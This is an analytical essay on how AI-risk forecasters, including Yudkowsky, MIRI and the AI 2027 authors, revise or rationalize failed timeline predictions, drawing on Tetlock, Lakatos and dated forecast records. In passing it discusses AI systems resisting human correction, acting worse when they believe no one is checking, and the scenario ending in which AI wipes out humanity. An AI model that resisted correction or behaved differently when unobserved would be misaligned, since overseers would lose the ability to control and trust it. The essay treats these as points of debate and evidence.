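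Yudkowsky's 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* deals with the charge of unfalsifiability more directly. It describes an imaginary Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The scheme's spokesman points out that every investor who withdrew after two years received 144% of what they put in. A critic says the scheme will collapse but can't promise a collapse within the next two years. The spokesman then calls the critic's theory unfalsifiable, since it could be true whether or not the next investors are paid.

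The critic replies that it is convenient when a theory is easy to refute, but a true theory may not be. If one person thinks coins found in the street are fair and another thinks they always land heads, a single toss can refute only the second person, but that is no reason to believe that the coins always land heads.

This answers the simplest objection, that a prediction without a date is empty. It helps much less with Barnett and colleagues' objection, that the prediction lacks support from existing AI. The coin example suggests a way to look for that support. It takes many tosses to test whether a coin is fair, and a theory of what training does to AI should likewise have consequences for many smaller cases that can be tested.

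The examples of easy calls also come from well-understood subjects. People have seen ice melt and Ponzi schemes collapse many times. Szilard had never seen a nuclear explosion, but when he wrote his warning, physicists had already split uranium and measured the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. There is no comparable evidence about superintelligence. Quirk similarly complains that the physics examples suggest a confidence close to that of a law of nature.

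Quirk also searched the book for every use of "easy call". The examples range from predicting in 1975 that future chess programs wouldn't throw away their queens to predicting that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Another, that Vesna Vulović would die in a 1972 plane crash, would have been wrong, because she survived. Quirk agrees that AI will greatly exceed human minds and *could* defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would choose to. He would stop its development whether the chance was 10%, 50% or 90%.

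Yudkowsky and Soares claim that safety methods must work on the first try, because people can test them only while AI is too weak to kill everyone. If so, the decisive evidence will come too late to be useful. Barnett and colleagues dispute the sharp line between the time before AI can kill everyone and the time after. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar stage, when it can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. If AIs went through a long stage of this kind and people could still correct them, that would be substantial evidence against the catastrophe claim, whereas it would be evidence for the claim if AIs resisted correction more as they became more capable.

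Somebody who says that nobody can know when AGI will arrive can't cite a near date as a reason for haste, although she can still say that it *might* be near. The comparison with *When Prophecy Fails* also doesn't fit a prediction of catastrophe with no date, because the 1956 theory applies only to beliefs specific enough for events to refute clearly. A believer in such a prediction never has to face a morning like the one in Martin's living room, so she avoids the embarrassment of a clear failure but also misses the chance to learn from it.

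### Tetlock's experts and their excuses

Forecasts with specific dates do fail, and most people who make them don't belong to a sect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how ordinary experts respond when their forecasts fail. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions over many years, on subjects such as inflation and war in Korea. On average, they did only slightly better than random guessing.

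In the research behind *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock asked experts, before the outcome was known, how confident they were in their own understanding of a situation. He also asked how likely various outcomes would be if that understanding was right, and how likely if it was wrong. He went back to them once the outcome was known. Their earlier answers gave him all the inputs for Bayes' rule, so he could compare how far they changed their minds with how far they should have by their own estimates.

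Many of the experts who had been wrong defended their views instead of revising them. Tetlock sorted their defences into seven kinds. None of his experts was forecasting AGI, so the examples in the table are invented.

| Defence | How an AI forecaster might put it | What would make it believable |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I said AGI by 2030 if investment kept growing, and it didn't." | She stated the condition beforehand. |
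| Something unexpected interfered | "A war cut off the supply of chips." | The shock was large enough to delay a forecast that was otherwise on course. |
| It almost happened | "They were one idea short." | Other people who know the work agree that it was close. |
| Off on timing | "It's still coming, only later." | The steps she expected on the way have arrived. |
| The subject is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast technology." | Her original range was wide. |
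| The right mistake | "Better to warn too early than too late." | She called the date a precaution at the time, not her best guess. |
| Unlikely things happen | "I always gave this outcome a 20% chance." | She published the 20%, and her other forecasts have scored well. |

Any of these defences can be true. Some of Tetlock's experts who had expected Communist hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union said that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded, which isn't absurd. But a forecaster can use these defences after almost any failure. One check is whether she also uses them when she has been right. If a technology arrives on the date she gave, she should be just as ready to say that it almost didn't, or that she was lucky with the timing.

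"The right mistake" differs from the other defences because it defends the decision to warn, not the belief behind the warning. A smoke alarm that sometimes goes off when somebody makes toast may still be worth having. But people who use this defence accept false alarms, so they shouldn't also ask the public to treat each warning as their best estimate of the danger.

Tetlock also compared hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea, with foxes, who draw on many smaller ones and tolerate contradictions between them. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that after surprises foxes moved about 59% as far as Bayes' rule prescribed and hedgehogs only 19%. Confidence in the short-timeline model should fall from 50% to 36%, but at those rates a typical fox would stop at about 42% and a typical hedgehog at about 47%. The hedgehog would still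 give the failed prophet's view a probability of about 41%, when it should be 1%.

In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. That looks rather like the stronger belief that Festinger, Riecken and Schachter described, but it occurred among professionals who hadn't made a cult member's sacrifices for their beliefs. This is a reason to be careful about comparing the AI risk community to a cult. If its members change their minds too slowly after a missed date, they may only be behaving as experts with one big idea usually do. A critic who likens them to a doomsday sect would have to show that they do worse than ordinary pundits.

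### Lakatos and the difference between repair and excuse

In *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1970) offered a way to tell which excuses for a failed prediction are legitimate. Karl Popper had argued that scientists should say in advance what would make them abandon a theory. Lakatos thought this was too simple, since good theories always face some awkward evidence and scientists rightly keep them while trying to explain it. In his view a critic has to offer something better, because "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory."

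He therefore judged a whole series of theories, each altered to deal with a problem in the one before. The series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts a fact people had no reason to expect. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A series that fails either test is degenerating. He rejected repairs that change the meaning of words to remove a contradiction without predicting anything new.

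The encyclopedia entry *Lakatos, Imre* contrasts two ways of defending a theory against contrary evidence. When astronomers found that Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory required, they kept the theory and proposed another planet. They could then work out where to point their telescopes, and they found Neptune. When fossils seemed to show that the earth was far older than the Bible allowed, Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the rocks with the fossils already in them. His idea removed the contradiction just as completely, but it gave nobody anything to look for. Hiram Edson's explanation of 1844, that Christ had entered a room in heaven, has the same fault.

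An AI forecaster who misses a date could revise her theory or rationalize the miss. Suppose she says that AGI is late because AI can't yet remember what it learns over a long project. That is an excuse if she only changes the date. To make it a revision, she could add that AI will keep improving at hour-long tasks but stall at month-long jobs, and that the gap will close once engineers solve the memory problem. Others could then prove her wrong within a year or two.

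Lakatos's test doesn't apply to every change of date. The forecaster who gives a constant 10% chance each year moves her median without altering her theory, so there is no repair to judge. Critics can fairly demand a new prediction from her only if she explains the miss by adding a reason that wasn't in her original forecast.

The same test applies to the catastrophe claim. "AIs only seem friendly because companies trained them to" is an excuse unless its supporters also predict that AIs will behave worse in situations their training didn't cover, or when they can tell that no one is checking, and that the difference will grow as they become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite AIs behaving strangely when users give them exotic inputs designed to trick them. Barnett and colleagues object that a superintelligence probably wouldn't face inputs chosen to confuse it. Their own theory, that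 people mostly get what they train for, predicts that developers will keep making AI more controllable even when it is powerful enough to resist. The two sides could therefore compare results before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Lakatos set no deadline for confirming a new prediction, which he accepted "may take an indefinite time". That is a difficulty for a theory about the end of the world. Governments can use his test to identify an empty repair as soon as somebody proposes it, but not to decide how long to wait for a promising one to be confirmed.

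### Five tests for a changed forecast

These arguments suggest five things to look for when someone changes a forecast about AI:

1. She fixed the terms in advance.
2. She publishes her misses.
3. Her forecasts move in both directions.
4. The size of each change is in proportion to the evidence.
5. Her related beliefs and plans change too.

Fixing the terms means saying what has to happen, by when and with what probability. Richard Ren has made some forecasts that are good examples. He gives an 85% chance that a leading AI system will score over 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by the end of August 2026. He also gives a 60% chance that AI will "meaningfully outperform" most trained people at forecasting world events by the end of November. "Meaningfully outperform" is too vague to be useful by itself, but Ren specifies what would count, including a better Brier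 score than well-regarded forecasting platforms on a representative set of questions. That leaves much less room for argument, though people could still disagree about what is "representative".

Statements about "AGI" rarely come with this much detail. Even careful forecasters can confuse people if they don't say clearly which number they are giving. Lifland and colleagues complain that newspapers compared the most likely year in their old forecast with a median from their new one, which made the change look larger than it was. They admit they hadn't displayed the old medians or the new mode very prominently.

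Publishing misses is hard because people forget what they used to think. A dated record that others can check guards against this. Lifland and colleagues have compiled one for two of their own forecasters, with links to many of the original statements. In two places, Eli Lifland writes that he has forgotten why he changed his estimate. Admitting this is to his credit, but without his reasons, nobody can now judge whether those changes were justified.

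Movement in both directions needs some care. Lifland's medians pass easily, since they fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025 and then rose to 2035 by that November. But an honest forecast can also move one way for years. With a constant 10% annual chance, the probability of AGI within five years is 41%. After a year without AGI, the probability that it will arrive by the same deadline is 34%, and it goes on shrinking every quiet year. The forecaster isn't biased, since there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in that first year and the probability would jump to 100%. The two possibilities average out at 41%:

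0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 34% ≈ 41%

How a forecaster responds to news, such as a surprisingly good or bad new AI system, helps show whether she is revising or rationalizing. If good results always lead her to predict an earlier date but bad results never lead her to predict a later one, she is rationalizing. So is a sceptic who treats each failure of AI as proof of its limits and each success as a trick.

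Proportion, meaning whether a forecaster changes her mind as much as the evidence warrants, is the hardest test to apply, because an outsider needs to know how likely the evidence was under each view. The best solution is Tetlock's method, in which the forecaster writes down, before a result is known, how likely it would be if she were right and how likely if she were wrong. Anyone can then calculate how much the result should change her confidence. Without such a record, an outsider can still recognise extreme cases, such as a person who gave a 95% chance to AGI by 2030 and, when 2030 has passed without it, is just as confident about 2033. Forecasters can also overreact. Someone who gave AGI a 20% chance by 2027 shouldn't become a complete sceptic in January 2028, because her own forecast made it likely that AGI would not have arrived by then.

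The last test is whether the new date affects anything else. A person whose median moves from 2028 to 2038 should lower her estimate of disaster before 2030, and she should probably also reconsider decisions that made sense only if time was short. Some forecasters have tied practical choices to their dates. In February 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% around then. If a forecaster who has done this moves the date later, others can ask whether the plan changed too.

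A missed forecast doesn't always require a change of plan. Stuart Russell's case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on AGI being close, so he has no reason to stop working on the problem if AGI is ten years further away. But it matters whether people say this before or after the forecast fails. If a campaigner explains in 2026 that she would do the same work even if AGI were 30 years off, others know what to expect of her. If she has been saying that only four years are left, and says in 2031 that the date was never important, she is defending her plan with a reason she didn't have when she made it.

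## Eliezer Yudkowsky's early dates and the changes in MIRI's argument

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, thought AI would most likely surpass human intelligence between 2008 and 2010. Few people in the AI risk community have been forecasting for so long, so his record is one of the best places to look for a failed prophecy. But many others have also been wrong about when AI would arrive, and his mistakes mean little unless they are compared with theirs.

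### Other people's dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities, the oldest from the 1950s. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which was renamed MIRI in 2013, had collected them from the literature. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, or the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance. He also marked which forecasters had relevant expertise, for example in AI research or software.

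Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Experts often disagreed by 50 years. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these followed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. They found little evidence for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

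They had expected experts to do badly, because people forecasting AGI almost never find out whether they were right. But in 2012 most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the study couldn't compare the accuracy of experts and non-experts. It found only that expertise made no visible difference to the dates people chose. The cluster at around 20 years doesn't prove bad faith, since anyone who assumed a constant 3.4% annual chance of AGI would always give a median date about 20 years away.

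Muehlhauser (2016), who had run MIRI before he joined the funder Open Philanthropy, read many of the old predictions in context. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how much hype there was. Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, in 1970 as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought human-level AI was more than 50 years off. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from three groups, one of them a tight-knit set of futurists from the 1990s. If Armstrong and Sotala's database is similar, it contains far fewer than 95 independent opinions.

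One of Muehlhauser's examples looks like honest revision. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machine intelligence would take off in 1978. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years. He had moved the date 16 years later in only eight years, as he should have if he had learned that the problem was harder than he thought.

Yudkowsky left unusually little room for being wrong in his 2001 prediction, though getting a date wrong was not unusual for a young futurist.

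### Yudkowsky's dates from 1999 to 2002

Yudkowsky's first fear was nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about 20. In it, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He was virtually certain that someone would deliberately misuse it, and thought it powerful enough to destroy the planet. He wanted the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than ours, to come first.

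In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky proposed to win this race by founding a nonprofit institute to help create a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. His target was 2010, or preferably 2005. He described this as "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. He announced the plan on a mailing list on New Year's Day, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, and wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

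A target is not a forecast, and if he had said nothing else the missed date would count for little. But he soon gave forecasts too. In January 2001 a correspondent recalled that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had gone from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky did not dispute this. In his reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he said that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". He gave these reasons for the change:

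- He had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers.
- The brain needs so much parallel processing only because its neurons are slow. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.
- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI somewhat faster.
- He had started asking how soon he needed to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity.

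The first two reasons were his own untested ideas, and only the third was new information about outside events. The fourth is a reason to plan for an early date but not to expect one.

Yudkowsky's most exact forecast is in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, from October 2001. He described a probability curve that peaked from 2008 to 2010 and fell "to below 5%" at 2005 and 2020, as long as the world went on more or less as usual and the Singularity Institute existed. Three months later, in *Re: When Singularity?*, he gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely.

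The October forecast missed badly, but how badly depends on what Yudkowsky meant by "below 5%". He later explained that he had chosen the range so that a Singularity outside it seemed unlikely, which suggests he gave less than a 5% chance to anything after 2020. If a sceptic in 2001 gave a 90% chance that 2020 would pass without a Singularity, an observer who trusted the two equally at the time should by 2021 have given Yudkowsky's view a weight of only about 5%. If he instead meant that the chance in the single year 2020 was below 5%, he could have left perhaps 20% for later years, and the observer should have ended at about 18%.

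Yudkowsky does well on the first of the five tests for a changed forecast, because he gave a range, a probability and conditions in advance. The conditions held, so he can't use them as an excuse. He does worse on proportion, because he moved his date 17 years earlier largely because of his own theories.

Yudkowsky has a mixed record of publicly acknowledging his missed predictions. He has disowned everything he wrote before 2003 and has written at some length about his early mistakes. But as far as Garfinkel could recall, he mainly explained in those essays why he took so long to see that AI itself could be the danger, and said little about why he got the dates wrong or thought so highly of his technical ideas. He retracted his reasons for wanting to build AI quickly, and disowned the dates along with the rest of his early writing.

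Yudkowsky seems to have disowned this work before 2008, the start of the period he had thought most likely. If so, his case differs from the failures Festinger studied, which require someone to still believe the prophecy when its date arrives. He changed his plans because of a new worry about what goals an AI would have, not because a date had passed. He came to think that nobody should build a powerful AI before learning how to make it safe.

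### Whether the record should count against him now

Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote his post after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a 2022 essay that gave humanity almost no chance of surviving AI. Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He saw the early dates as part of a pattern of dramatic, overconfident predictions.

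Garfinkel's main later example is a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement whose AI, after a few deep insights, would rewrite itself and quickly become overwhelmingly powerful. He thought this would take little computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on what an AI had learned, and progress since then fits Hanson's view better. (Hanson also praised Cyc, which Garfinkel calls a dead end.) Yudkowsky was plainly wrong about how people would build today's AI, but it is still undecided whether a later AI could suddenly improve itself.

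Yudkowsky's youth is a fair excuse for the 1999 essay, and Garfinkel partly accepts it. But Garfinkel also points out that the essay closely resembles Yudkowsky's current belief that a new technology will almost certainly kill everyone soon. At 20, Yudkowsky helped to set up an institute because of his belief, which few people that age do. Youth is a weaker excuse for the debate with Hanson, when he was in his late twenties.

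The selection of examples is a bigger problem. Garfinkel called them "cherry-picked" and said that Yudkowsky's full record would look better. A list of misses can show that someone makes mistakes, but not how often. Garfinkel thought the method was fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not adequately explained how to weigh this record against Yudkowsky's long experience with the subject.

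Another researcher replied in the discussion that anyone breaking new ground will have a mixed track record, and that most people have no such list of errors because they never made a big claim. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone's. The researcher also considered the effective altruism community's move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade better evidence than anything in the post.

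That last argument is weak. Agreement among people who read the same essays is the kind of support Festinger thought believers rely on when they can't check a belief. Better evidence comes from outsiders such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who came to share the worry, although neither shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

Garfinkel answered that an original thinker need not be good at probabilities, and that the probabilities matter. Another participant gave the example of work to stop a pandemic from causing extinction, which is worth doing only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. If doom from AI is 50% likely, the work matters in half of possible futures, but at 99.99% it matters in one out of 10,000. A funder who took the second figure literally would drop the work. The most sensible view seems to be that Yudkowsky's record is a reason to read his arguments but distrust his numbers.

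### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky's defenders can point to a later forecast that went better. In 2021 he argued at length with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. They looked for a disagreement that could soon be tested and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, AIs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

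Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's. If their probabilities were exactly 16% and 8%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favor him by two to one. But both men thought it probably wouldn't happen. On those figures, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The superforecasters gave it 2.3% and did worse than both.

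By the five tests, this is the best episode in his record. Both men fixed the terms and the odds beforehand, which leaves little room to argue about how much the result should change anyone's view. He also doesn't always err in the same direction, since he expected far too much of AI in 2001 and too little in 2021. But the episode covers only one question, which has almost no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone.

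### Knowing what people want and caring about it

MIRI developed its argument before there were language models, and some of its best-known examples are about machines that carry out a request in a disastrous way. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user who wants his mother out of a burning building asks for her to be as far from its centre as possible. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

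GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has no trouble seeing that the user wants his mother alive. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI should therefore have become more hopeful. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, separated two tasks:

1. Produce something that a computer can use to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
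2. Build an AI that cares about those judgements and acts on them.

Barnett thinks MIRI used to say both tasks were hard. GPT-4 is substantial progress on the first, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes, or that MIRI ever thought a superintelligence would fail to *understand* people.

He has texts to support this. MIRI's Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

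Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed the point. He said he had always expected that a superintelligence would easily predict what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to want the same things. Because human values are complicated, there is a lot to get into the AI's motives, and building an AI that can describe those values does not solve that problem. In May 2024 he added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting it and pointing out that the device in the story is not an AI.

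MIRI's own technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, supports both sides. It warns that a system clever enough to work out its makers' goals will not necessarily pursue them, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. So MIRI did not invent the distinction between knowing people's goals and caring about them to explain away GPT-4. (Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has since agreed that the comparison with evolution has limited value, though he still finds it useful.) But the agenda also calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, and suggests that AI should learn them from data, which is roughly what GPT-4 did.

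The strongest part of Barnett's case concerns the order of events. In a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger argued that an AI's goals would come from programmers who didn't fully understand human values, and that the AI would understand those values only when it was too late to matter. His argument assumes that AI masters human language only shortly before it becomes dangerous. In 2010, when someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", he answered, "Well said." Bensinger has since admitted that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT-4's command of language so early, and called it "an update to some of our models of AI".

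MIRI was therefore wrong about something that matters. Developers now have machines that understand human wishes fairly well and are still weak enough to correct, and they can use this understanding when they train the next ones. How much more hopeful that should make anyone depends on the odds of solving the second task. Suppose that in 2016 somebody gave the first task a 50% chance of success and the second 4%, for a 2% chance of a good outcome. If GPT-4 had completely solved the first task, the chance of a good outcome would double to 4%, and doom would still be 96% likely. Somebody who had given both tasks a 50% chance should have cut the probability of doom from 75% to 50%.

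Soares has said that the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, so he can consistently claim to be in the first position. But nobody can check whether MIRI changed its mind by the right amount, because it hadn't published such figures before GPT-4. MIRI therefore fails the first test, and the fourth can't be applied. It does better at admitting misses, thanks to Bensinger.

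The distinction between knowing and caring is also hard to test. One commenter asked Barnett why GPT-4's moral advice should help any more than calling a stranger to ask what is good. Another asked Barnett's opponents how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. The second question is harder for MIRI, because without a way to tell the difference, MIRI is again open to the charge that nothing could refute its theory.

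### From research to public warning

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with a plan to build superhuman AI, and later turned to the mathematics of making such an AI safe. In late 2020 it announced that the main research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky became more pessimistic over the same period. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. By 2022 he thought it almost certain. In January 2024 MIRI said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, with the aim of an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in 2025.

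MIRI failed, grew more certain and then looked for converts, which sounds very like the group in *When Prophecy Fails*. But its failure to solve a problem is some evidence that the problem is hard, so it had reason to become more pessimistic, though going from 50% to near-certainty is a large change to base on the failure of one small institute. Persuading governments to stop is also the obvious thing to try next if research can't succeed in time, and far more people were willing to listen after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

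Recruiting was not new either. In a section of *The Plan to Singularity* called "Spreading the right memes", Yudkowsky wanted to win over programmers and rich people in Silicon Valley. He thought it would be safest if hardly anyone else heard of the Singularity or believed in it. He also told supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if that failed. He now asks governments to ban what he once hoped to build. He has changed his plans along with his beliefs, so he passes the last of the five tests.

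He has also mostly stopped giving dates, apart from a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that humanity will be gone by 2030. That may be the right lesson from 2001, but it makes his present forecast much harder to check than the one he sent to a mailing list at 22.

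## AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed it

Eliezer Yudkowsky has mostly stopped giving dates for AI, but the AI Futures Project now publishes new ones every few months. It also grades its old predictions in public and keeps a dated record of how its forecasters' opinions have changed, which makes it the best-documented case of people in the AI risk community dealing with their own forecasts.

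### What the scenario predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In mid-2025, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, are clumsy and few people use them. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has a model that is very good at helping with AI research. AI starts to automate coding in early 2026, and China then merges its AI projects to catch up. In March 2027, OpenBrain has AI that codes better than its best engineers, and by the end of that year AI has improved itself into a superintelligence.

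AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control of AI, but power passes to a small group of technology magnates and members of the US government.

AI 2027's stated goal was "predictive accuracy", although its authors disagreed about the dates. Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI progress to take off, but his median was 2028. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he and others on the team had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. One author later recalled that most of them had thought the most likely year was around 2027 or 2028.

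### Four milestones and a table of dates

The group's forecasts are easy to misread because they concern different milestones.

- A **Superhuman Coder** can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.
- An **Automated Coder** is good enough that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This is a slightly lower bar.
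- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that the company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. The group uses this as its definition of AGI, which is stricter than most.

Lifland and colleagues compiled the AGI medians up to January 2026. The AI Futures Project published the Automated Coder medians for January and April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave those for August.

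| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
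| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast of "mid 2028" is for a lower milestone than his April 2025 forecast of "2028", so the similar dates do not show that he returned to his original forecast. In April 2026 he also moved his AGI median about a year and a half earlier, to around the middle of 2029.

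### Why the dates moved later in 2025

Kokotajlo explained in November 2025 that AI was advancing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland said he moved his median in July because there was evidence that AI tools might be slowing programmers down, and because the group had corrected errors in its timeline model. METR had run a randomised trial in which experienced developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI.

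The pseudonymous blogger titotal had published a long critique of that model in June. It relied on METR's measure of a **time horizon**, the length of task (in the time it takes a skilled person) that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings there could ever be take

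5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in just over four years, whether AI can now complete hour-long tasks or only one-second tasks. Titotal objected that the authors had too little evidence for such a curve, and that it made their result depend very little on what AI could already do.

There is some case for a curve of this kind, because an AI that could do everything a person can would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks. But the choice of curve greatly affects the forecast, and the authors have since come close to conceding this. By August 2026 they described time horizons as a method with "huge weaknesses". They weren't sure that any finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, and they acknowledged that disagreement about the curve's shape could lead to "vastly different predictions".

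Titotal also noticed that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model. The graph showed time horizons growing faster than the model predicted for a world in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. The authors later admitted the error.

Lifland had put his own median for a Superhuman Coder at 2030, when two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028, partly to allow for errors in the model. This was sensible, and it meant that the criticism weakened the model more than his forecast. Kokotajlo's dates were closer to the model's and left less room for such errors.

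The group replaced the model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which also simulates how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters still adjust its results. In January, Lifland moved the model's date for an Automated Coder a year and a half later and its date for AGI a year and a half earlier, because he thought progress would be faster than the model showed once AI could do the coding. These adjustments may well improve the forecast, but they also mean that the model's forecast can be wrong when the forecaster's is right, or vice versa.

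### Why they moved earlier again

By April 2026, new AI models had done better than the group expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR had revised its measurements, and models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast recent trend.

Kokotajlo made one further change that is harder to check. He had thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years, and he reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months:

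log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6.3 months

His impression may have been right, but it was a judgement about where to set the threshold and did not measure how fast AI was approaching it.

In August the group added two other ways to date the Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on **uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. The simplest version of the second method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

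log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028. In the fuller model, all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he settled on November 2027. He was struck by the agreement and took it as a reason for slightly more confidence.

It was weak evidence, however, because Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs to all three methods, and the methods differed only in how they located the Automated Coder within the same larger model. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results before choosing.

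The three forecasters were also less certain than a reader might assume from their medians. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Brendan Halstead's 80% range ran to 2050 and Lifland's to 2070. Lifland probably described his uncertainty honestly, but almost nothing that happens in the next few years could show his range to be wrong.

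### How the group graded itself

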